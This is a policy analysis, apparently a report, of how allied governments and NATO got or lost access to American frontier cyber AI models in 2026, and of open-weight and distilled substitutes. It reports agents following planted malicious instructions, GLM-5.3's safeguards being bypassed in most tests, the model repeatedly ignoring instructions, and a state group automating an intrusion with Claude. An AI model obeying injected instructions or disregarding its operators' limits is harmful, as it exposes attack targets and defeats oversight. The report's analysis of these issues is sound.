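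A trusted access programme relaxes these limits for users the company has vetted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates the difference with a published flaw in web software. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploits the flaw. For a vetted user, it wrote the code but would not try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gives to a smaller group, carried out the attack and took over a test server. OpenAI says it trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable. The main benefit to an ally of moving up a level is therefore fewer refusals.

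Anthropic reorganised its own scheme on 6 October into three levels, which it describes in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malware. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to find their weaknesses. Up to 75 people in an organisation may use it.
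- Specialized Access covers tests of the most critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks, for up to 25 people.

Government teams can apply for all three. For Red Team Access, they have to name their leader, give evidence of their skill and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, which has the fewest restrictions, "in collaboration with the US government", so an allied agency that wants it needs Washington's goodwill as well as the company's. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

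These rules suit a defence ministry that wants to protect its own networks but not one that wants to attack an enemy's, because a network's owner must authorise any test. Anthropic also forbids physical damage and the mass destruction of data at every level. Before the company broke with the Pentagon, its military contract gave American forces looser terms that allowed offensive cyber operations. An ally in the programme may therefore be able to do less than an American command with the same model.

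Anthropic also stores participants' data by default so that it can monitor for misuse. A foreign cyber agency would have to let an American company keep prompts that may describe security flaws in the agency's own networks. Organisations already exempt from data storage can keep that exemption for internal work.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing was the first programme of this kind to matter to allies. Anthropic opened it on 7 April 2026 to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview for defence. The eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, all have their headquarters in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Participants reach the model through Anthropic's service or those of Amazon, Google and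 Microsoft.

Foreign governments first got access as testers. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could run evaluations at the start. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's model-testing body, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete complex, multi-stage attack simulations, according to Particle News' *OpenAI launches Daybreak to challenge Anthropic's Mythos in cyber defense*. Evaluators learn what a model can do and can warn their own government, but access for evaluation is not the same as permission to search a country's hospitals and military networks for flaws.

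On 2 June Anthropic announced a much larger group of about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose them after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. Most supply critical infrastructure such as power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical member could affect more than 100 million people.

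Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times obtained a partial list of their countries, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces. The 14 countries listed are Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

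Eight of the 14 belong to NATO, which has 32 members. India and Switzerland have no defence treaty with the United States. Poland and the Baltic states, the allies most exposed to Russia, are missing, though they may be among the countries the newspaper did not name. A country's place on the list is also weak evidence that its armed forces have access, because Anthropic was choosing organisations whose software many people depend on. For example, a French power company could have Mythos while the French army did not.

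Newly announced members still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access, and the Commerce Department's letter arrived ten days after the announcement.

### OpenAI's offers to the Five Eyes and the EU

OpenAI courted governments more directly. By 16 April it had given GPT-5.4-Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-5.5-Cyber, to American and British government testers, according to its announcement, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The following week it demonstrated the model to about 50 US federal cyber specialists and began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

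OpenAI held the briefings to get these governments vetted and signed up, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. Intelligence ties therefore got the Five Eyes governments an early sales briefing, but apparently not easier vetting. Axios did not report which of the four foreign governments later got the model.

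The European Union was next to get access. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in limited preview on 7 May, and the European Commission then confirmed that EU cyber teams would get it to evaluate and possibly use, Particle News reported. By 1 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier was saying that the EU had access to the model. The EU was still asking Anthropic for access to Mythos.

### What allied users lost in June

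Allied agencies lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June along with everyone else. The difference appeared in what each group could still use.

The Commerce Department's letter did not mention Mythos Preview, the older model that most Glasswing members had. Several members kept it, including the American industrial security company Dragos, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had an invitation to join Glasswing but learned that week that access was no longer possible. Techzine infers that Anthropic was judging organisations one by one with the export rules in mind. That is plausible, but Anthropic did not explain its criteria, and it may instead have stopped admitting new foreign members until the rules were clear.

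Agencies that had also signed up with OpenAI were better off, because the letter applied only to Anthropic. The EU could continue with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* noted that OpenAI updated that model and expanded Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, while Anthropic's new models were offline. But a second American supplier protects an ally only when action is taken against the first alone, as the limited release of GPT-5.6 soon showed.

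### The dispute around the Ankara summit

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the ban ended. Stanciuc, drawing on Politico's reporting, wrote that European allies were tired of waiting for Washington to decide who could use the most capable cyber models. By then, they knew that Mythos had found flaws in classified American systems within hours in a US government test.

Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that every capability available to adversaries is also available to allies if they move first. But allies did not control when they would get Mythos, so they could hardly move first with it.

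Stanciuc expected the formal agenda to barely mention the dispute. NATO was not an obvious place to settle it, because companies owned the models and the US Commerce Department had the power to block them. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* pointed out that the department kept that power after lifting the ban. By then, Anthropic and the administration had resumed work on the Glasswing expansion.

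Much of the bargaining was instead between the United States and the EU. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of AI hardware and critical minerals. An EU delegation was also in the United States to arrange a technology dialogue that would probably cover frontier models. Regnier told reporters that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", which suggests the EU expected the United States to ask for changes to its technology rules. Trump told Axios, "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot," and said that Europeans were "losing their way entrepreneurially".

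Allies outside Europe had similar worries. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help design the controls rather than have "something that gets imposed" on them.

### American review before British tests

The United Kingdom had the best access of any ally in the spring, but by September it was also waiting. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked that new models be withheld from the UK AI Security Institute until after a US review. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations two days before Politico's report.

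Anthropic had already kept its newest model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. The company announced that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners. The institute had no legal claim to the model. Leading companies had voluntarily let the institute test models before release since its founding in 2023.

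A senior US official told Politico that putting the American review first had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But in April, OpenAI announced access for the American and British testers in a single sentence and gave no sign that the British had to wait. Either the Americans finished first without OpenAI mentioning it, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

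The request concerned the order of testing and did not rule out British tests. But an evaluator who gets a model after its release cannot warn the developer before release, and no one has published a time limit for the American review. Within two weeks Anthropic had put Mythos 5.1 into its reorganised verification programme. The programme's published criteria concern identity, security practices and type of work, and do not mention nationality. Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1, is open to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists through similar programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

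### OpenAI's models at NATO

NATO and OpenAI had been talking since at least March, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering a contract for the alliance's unclassified networks. Techzine reported that Sam Altman first gave staff the impression that the contract would cover all NATO networks, and that an OpenAI spokesperson said he had misspoken.

On 17 November, OpenAI disclosed in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs much of the alliance's information technology, was giving NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's cyber models through Daybreak. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, described this as OpenAI's best cyber technology. Neither *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) nor *NATO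 uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (Fox and Lion, 2026) names the version, so it is hard to say whether NATO has the same one as American agencies.

NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a month, counting both input and output. This shows that NATO's access began before the announcement and that its staff were doing more than a trial. The figure is for the busiest month and does not measure how many flaws they found. At the price that Anthropic set for Mythos Preview, 300 billion tokens would cost $7.5 million if all of them were input, though OpenAI may charge NATO far less. Dylan Browne, NCIA's general manager, said that the agency would use its experience to control costs and "evaluate competing solutions", which implies that NATO does not intend to depend on OpenAI alone.

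NATO operators also used Daybreak in Crossed Swords, an exercise in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre based in Estonia, organised the exercise. Participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on keeping people in charge. Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, described the exercise as training for offensive operations that combine cyber attacks with physical force.

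OpenAI offers the programme to defenders, but the organisers of an exercise own the targets and can authorise attacks on them. In a real operation, OpenAI's general rules for trusted access would block the exploitation of other people's systems. Unless NATO's contract contains an exception, NATO's operators have practised with agents that they could not use in the same way in a war.

Zorz reported that France's cyber agency ANSSI and agencies in Germany and Poland also use OpenAI's models, and that Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure, although Ukraine is not a NATO member.

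The European results are the best public evidence of how useful this access is. ENISA, which in June lost its chance to use Mythos, used OpenAI models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and all four now have fixes. Poland's computer emergency team found six in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the models and checked the findings on real devices. In a wider review of 27 software projects, maintainers judged 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent as real. ENISA and its partner used several companies' models for that review, so the rate does not measure OpenAI's models alone. The review also covered source code, and reviewers did not test the software while it was running, as Fox and Lion noted.

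NATO is spending heavily on this kind of work. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026) reported in December that the alliance was using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

### NATO's version of Maven

A shared military system is the route closest to an arms sale. In March 2025 NCIA bought a NATO version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's military missions. The purchase took about six months from the statement of requirements, which is very fast for NATO. The system gave allied staff the same kind of tool that American commands use.

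Palantir can connect different language models to Maven for different customers, so NATO's version may not use the same models as the American one. There is no public list of the models in NATO's version. The Pentagon has moved the American version off Claude. Its ban on Anthropic covers its own contracts, and a sale to NATO is probably not one of them, so Palantir may have been free to leave Claude in NATO's version.

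Differences between the two programs called Maven could cause trouble in a joint operation. An American officer using one and a Belgian officer using the other might look at the same map and get different summaries of the same reports, without either knowing why.

The June shutdown probably did not disrupt NATO's Maven, because the two restricted models had been on sale for only three days. A longer or wider ban could remove a language model from a system that NATO's headquarters relies on, even though the alliance's contract is with Palantir and it has done nothing to offend the model's developer.

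### Who got what, and why

| Date in 2026 | Ally | Access gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | United Kingdom | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber for evaluation |
| April | Other Five Eyes members | Briefings on GPT-5.4-Cyber and a chance to apply |
| May to July | European Union | GPT-5.5-Cyber, but not Mythos |
| 2 June | Organisations in more than 15 countries | Places in Project Glasswing, subject to security checks |
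| 12 June | All foreign nationals | Loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and of ENISA's place in Glasswing |
| 1 July | All allies | Fable 5 again |
| September | United Kingdom | No early test of Mythos 5.1 |
| By November | NATO, France, Germany, Poland and Ukraine | OpenAI's cyber models |

Treaty ties explain little about which countries get access to American models. NATO membership gave no country a right to a model, and OpenAI announced NATO's access seven months after it briefed the Five Eyes. Glasswing included organisations from Switzerland and India, while most NATO members were absent from the published list.

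Intelligence ties seemed to help in April, when the British tested early and OpenAI approached the Five Eyes. But Bloomberg describes the British institute as the world's best-funded government AI body, and it had tested models for years, so companies had good reason to want its opinion regardless of what intelligence London shared with Washington. Intelligence ties protected no one in June and did not keep the United Kingdom ahead in September. Partner agencies may still secretly receive models, or the flaws that models find.

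Commercial interest seems to explain the choice of recipients better. Anthropic picked organisations whose software matters to the most people, and many of these organisations were also promising customers. OpenAI offered European governments a cyber model while its main competitor was holding one back, then won NATO as a user. Axios observed that selective access lets both companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals.

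The timing of access depended more on Washington. American officials took part in the Glasswing expansion, stopped it ten days later, allowed it to resume and then asked to see new models first. An ally that wants a model early therefore has to persuade a company that it is worth serving and hope that the US government does not object. The government has published no rules on when it might do so.

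## What armed forces use when they lack American models

An armed force without access to American frontier models can buy a model from a company in its own country, run an open-weight model on its own computers, or use a model that its developer improved by distilling an American one. Many countries combine these options with American products. In France, the cyber agency uses OpenAI's models while the armed forces are getting French ones.

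| Substitute | Capability | Control | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| National supplier | Depends on the company, usually behind the best American models | The buyer's own law and contract apply, but updates come from one company | High if the model runs on the ministry's computers |
| Open-weight model | A few months behind, more in cyber operations | Nobody can withdraw or change it, and nobody has to support it | High, since no prompts leave the building |
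| Distilled model | Close to the original on the tasks copied, less certain elsewhere | Complete over the result, but further copying needs access to the original | The copying shows the American company what the copier wants, though the result can run in private |

The June ban gave allies a new reason to look for substitutes. Two days after Anthropic disabled its models, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The European Union had begun a programme earlier that month to rely less on foreign cloud and AI companies. But Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country is close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips. A country with its own model may therefore still need American-designed hardware to run it.

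### France and Mistral

On 8 January 2026, the day before Hegseth signed the 30-day memo, France's armed forces ministry announced a three-year framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris developer. The agreement covers all the armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission, the national aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026), a Reuters report, states that the models will run on France's own infrastructure. The ministry did not disclose the contract's value.

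AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, oversees the agreement. It also builds and integrates AI systems and fields them on a large scale, according to AASSDN, an association of former French intelligence staff. AMIAD signed a preliminary agreement with Mistral in March 2025, the Ministère des Armées announced. By April 2026 the two were doing joint research on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle images as well as text, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

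*France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, an article in the trade publication Army Recognition, says France chose Mistral to avoid depending on American companies, whose data may be subject to American law even when stored in Europe. It says the French army is likely to use the models to summarise reports, translate manuals and search maintenance records, but notes that these uses are inferred from the contract's scope and Mistral's products.

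France still relies partly on an American supplier for its military AI hardware. The ministry runs a classified supercomputer, Asgard, which it calls the most powerful in Europe for classified AI work. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms group Orange supplied it together. An American export ban could delay spare parts or a successor, but it would not stop the French models already running on Asgard.

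Using Mistral keeps France independent, but it gives French officers weaker models than the best public ones, which are American, or the best open ones, which are Chinese. The difference may matter little for the office work that Army Recognition expects.

France's agreement with Mistral has no publicly known equivalent of the 30-day rule. Hegseth can make speed a condition of purchase because several American companies compete for his contracts. France has one leading national developer, so if Mistral is late with a new model, the ministry cannot switch to a faster supplier without giving up some of the independence it is paying for.

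### Britain, Germany and two Asian allies

Britain has kept closer to American suppliers. In September 2025 its Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir, and Google Cloud announced a £400 million contract to supply the ministry with a secure cloud. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, British companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said in June 2026 that they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The term "sovereign" is used loosely here, since Thales UK belongs to a French group. The companies are also a long way from having a working model.

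British rules on military AI concentrate on who is accountable for the risk. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for AI and requires more senior approval for riskier projects. It bases its requirements on what a system might do rather than on a model's release date, as Hegseth's memo does. A low-risk British project could still move quickly.

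Germany buys American software but keeps it on its own premises. In May 2025 BWI, which runs the German armed forces' computer systems, chose a version of Google's cloud that works without a connection to Google. It planned to have two such clouds by the end of 2027, mainly for business software. As with Claude Gov at the Pentagon, the supplier cannot switch the system off remotely, but the customer still depends on the supplier for updates. For weapons, German industry has looked to Europe, and in February 2025 the defence company Helsing agreed with Mistral to develop AI models for military use.

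Japan's most detailed rules concern weapons research. Under guidelines its defence ministry published in June 2025, officials sort AI projects into high and low risk. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review and a technical review, and a lethal weapon that works without human involvement cannot pass. Like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the guidelines barely cover chatbots that help staff write plans.

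South Korea had to decide what counts as a national model. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete to build one. In January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver, partly because Naver's model used a pretrained component from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight model family. The contest was civilian, but a defence ministry that buys from a national supplier faces the same problem, because the supplier may have built its model from another developer's weights.

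None of these four countries has published a deadline like Hegseth's. Their governments worry more about where a model runs, who can cut it off and who approved it. This caution is less of a disadvantage for them than it would be for the Pentagon, because they can let American forces find the early faults.

### Running an open-weight model

An army that downloads a model gets much of what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic, because the developer cannot alter or retire that copy or see the prompts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists these benefits.

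These models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyber attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year of their release. This matters to units in the field, which may have only a laptop and no connection.

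The main drawback of using a Chinese model is trust, because having the weights does not show an army what the developer trained into it. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by the browser maker Mozilla, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. South Korea's defence ministry blocked DeepSeek's online service in February 2025 over data security. Running the weights locally solves that problem because no data goes to China, but any hidden fault would be downloaded with the model.

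Chinese models have also been easier to mislead. US government testers found in 2025 that agents using DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using American models. An enemy could plant such instructions in a document it expects an agent to read. GLM-5.2 may resist such attacks better than other Chinese open models, according to the US standards institute (NIST, 2026).

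A force that rules out Chinese models can use an American one such as Amazon's Ergo. Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla. Other governments have fewer doubts about Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, according to RUSI, which warns that American restrictions could push more countries toward Chinese models.

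### How far behind the open models are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models on sale to the public. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using a general index of ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The top open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. The first public closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. By December, the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

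The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind, so a force that refuses Chinese models is about three months further behind.

Sixty-four days is close to the 56 or so that Gemini 3.1 Pro took to reach GenAI.mil. An army that installed Kimi on the day its weights came out would therefore have had a model about as far behind the public frontier as the one American staff received. Few armies could do that, since they have their own security approvals. But slow deployment can erase most of an American lead of two or three months.

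In an October 2026 Epoch AI study of cyber ability by Lee and Barry, the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Epoch AI puts many benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a system's expected score on a benchmark is σ(a(C − D)). Here C is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, σ is an S-shaped curve from zero to one, and a is the slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. To measure one field, Epoch AI keeps the estimates of difficulty and slope and recalculates each system's ability from that field's tests alone. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the cyber version also adds security benchmarks that are not in the general index.

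The two gaps differ partly because the added tests focus on building exploits, the working code that takes advantage of a flaw. Epoch AI used about fifteen cyber benchmarks, and most of them measure this skill. Closed models improved sharply at it in April with Claude Mythos Preview. The lag is uneven in Z.ai's own results, where GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8, but only 54.4 against 78.0 on a test of exploiting them, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

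The studies also cover different models. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, while Epoch AI scored Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released publicly. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out after Epoch AI's study. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open model to match Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days, or just under five months, after Anthropic released Mythos 5, so the cyber gap on these tests may be somewhat smaller than Epoch AI's figure.

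In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The networks in the July tests had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either kind of model would perform against a guarded military system.

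Public benchmarks may overstate how good open models are, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote itself.

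| What the study measures | Published | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, latest models (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can finish (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cyber tasks and simulated attacks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber, mostly exploits (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

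These measures all compare models with a moving frontier, but an army may care more about what a model can do at all. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks from Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. That would concern a commander who has to keep an attack within legal limits, though a criminal may not mind.

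### What the Chinese military is known to use

China's armed forces can use these models with the developer's help, and American firms do not offer their services to China. Most of the public evidence comes from tenders, research papers and patents, which show what military units and their suppliers want or have tried, but rarely what is in service.

The clearest early use was medical. In March 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that a general hospital of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had installed a DeepSeek model to suggest treatment plans to doctors. The month before, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented the P60, a military vehicle that the company said could use DeepSeek to carry out combat-support missions by itself.

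Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records for *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (October 2025) and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. A US official had told Reuters in June that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records, but that count included suppliers to the defence industry, which may explain much of the difference. The official also alleged that DeepSeek was willingly helping Chinese military and intelligence operations. The number of mentions cannot prove this, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights without the company's knowledge.

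| Evidence | What it documents | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital installation | A military hospital uses DeepSeek in medicine | That combat units use it in the same way |
| Tenders naming DeepSeek | PLA units want products built on it | That suppliers delivered them and they work |
| Norinco's P60 | An arms maker advertises a vehicle with DeepSeek | That the PLA has put it into service |
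| Planning research at Xi'an Technological University | Researchers say their system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds | That its assessments are good or that commanders rely on them |

The Xi'an researchers compared their 48 seconds with 48 hours for human planners. Like the American claim about operations orders written in six weeks, this comparison measures speed, not quality. Reuters could not verify the claims it found in these papers.

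The PLA buys AI from many companies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University, examines 2,857 award notices for AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Almost three-quarters of the organisations that had won at least two contracts were companies outside the traditional state-owned defence industry. Award notices are better evidence than tenders because the PLA had at least chosen a supplier. But these contracts predate the January 2025 release of R1, DeepSeek's best-known model, so they show more about how the PLA buys AI than about which language models it runs.

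Chinese state hackers have also used American models. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that a state-sponsored group had used Claude to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. RUSI notes that the model was commercially available and that the group had built its own software around it. The group evidently found hosted access worth having despite Chinese alternatives, but this let Anthropic see what it was doing and close the accounts.

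### Distillation and the accusations of copying

Distillation helps to explain why Chinese developers stay so close to American ones, though nobody has measured how much it contributes. It means training one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. The developer needs only the teacher's answers, so the method works even when the teacher is a closed model. Companies also use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

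In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026), the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum argues that distillation, which trains a "student" model on another model's answers, weakens American controls on chips because it needs much less computing power than training a model from scratch. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. That comparison exaggerates the saving. The Stanford team started from Llama and used an OpenAI model's answers to teach it to follow instructions, so the $600 doesn't include the cost of training Llama itself. A Chinese company still needs many chips to build a strong student.

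Elbaum also calls distillation a major driver of China's progress, citing a popular ranking in which the American lead fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. The ranking doesn't show why the lead shrank. Better algorithms, smuggled chips and skilled Chinese researchers could all have contributed.

Anthropic made the most specific accusation in February 2026, when it said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China, according to the Washington Examiner. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, can see what an account asks but not how the answers are used. Its evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers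 is therefore stronger than its evidence of how much copying them improved any one model.

The White House and its critics disagree about how good distilled models are. Kratsios wrote that they "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. The day after the memo, Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, citing the cyber ability of GLM-5.1. Both can be right about different tasks. A distilled model best matches the original on the kinds of tasks its developer asked the original about, and further training can make it better than the original in a field the developer cares about. An army therefore can't learn much from a distilled model's programming score about how well it would handle logistics or intelligence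 reports.

Safeguards may not survive the process, since a developer can leave refusals out of the training data. Some Chinese open models have weak safeguards, whatever the cause. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but failed against Claude. The study concedes that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

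### Countermeasures and their limits

A company can check who its customers are and close accounts that seem to be collecting training data. It can also hide its model's detailed reasoning, since another model would learn more from that reasoning than from the answers alone. Both measures affect honest customers. A bank that tests an assistant with a million similar questions may appear to be collecting training data, and users who can't see the reasoning have a harder time finding mistakes in it.

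When only one company blocks distillation, copiers mostly move to its competitors. Kratsios therefore promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate and develop common methods for detecting distillation, according to the Washington Examiner. He also said the administration would look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Sanctions could make copying more expensive, but they cannot recover answers already collected or withdraw a student model whose weights are already public.

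Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place liaison officers inside frontier companies. When the officers saw an important new ability coming, the company would give the military exclusive access for a time before releasing the model. This would prevent distillation during that time, because copiers could not query the model. But the company would lose sales, ordinary users would have to wait, and copying could begin on the day of release. The military would benefit only if it fielded the model before the public release, which the Pentagon's record on GenAI.mil makes doubtful.

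Elbaum also proposes continually refining models with fresh data from military operations and running automated safety checks on each version. This may give more lasting protection. A rival can question the public version of Gemini or ChatGPT and train its own model on the answers, but it cannot copy what a model has learned from classified data this way if that model answers only on a classified network.

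## The arguments for and against sharing with allies

Near the end of the Biden administration, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) predicted that a defining question of US foreign policy might soon be how widely to share American AI. Its examples were emerging economies such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. By the summer of 2026, treaty allies were asking for access too. Most of the debate over sharing concerns hosted access.

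### Compatible tools and a shared defence

Allied forces that fight together need compatible tools. In *Allies and partners*, an Atlantic Council brief, Scott and Pan (2026) call for common AI standards among allied countries, though not specifically for armed forces. The military argument assumes that a model changes how quickly a staff can work. If American planners can write an operations order in six weeks and an ally needs nine months, the joint plan takes nine months. Nationality rules also cause problems inside a combined headquarters. Under the June directive, a British officer on exchange with an American command would have needed a licence to use a model that American colleagues could use without one.

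But two staffs can exchange maps and reports without using the same model, as long as they share a data format, just as they can talk over radios from different manufacturers. Using different models also makes a fault in one less likely to mislead the whole alliance. The argument therefore supports giving allies comparable models, but not necessarily the newest American one on the day of its release.

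The case for a shared defence is stronger. In Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, a former Pentagon cyber strategist points out that American bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications. An attacker who cannot get into a base's network might still cut off its electricity through a Japanese utility. In its plan for cyber defence, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI also notes that many critical systems cross borders, and promises to extend trusted access to democratic allies over time.

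This argument mainly supports giving models to utilities and network operators. Sharing them with an allied army's planning staff would need a separate justification. The argument also assumes that the ally can repair the flaws it finds. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical model of attackers and defenders, treats finding flaws and patching them as separate bottlenecks, so improving one does little once the other is the limit. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repairs as a queue and concludes that faster discovery is not enough by itself. An ally with a long repair queue may need engineers more than a better model.

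### Keeping allies from rival suppliers

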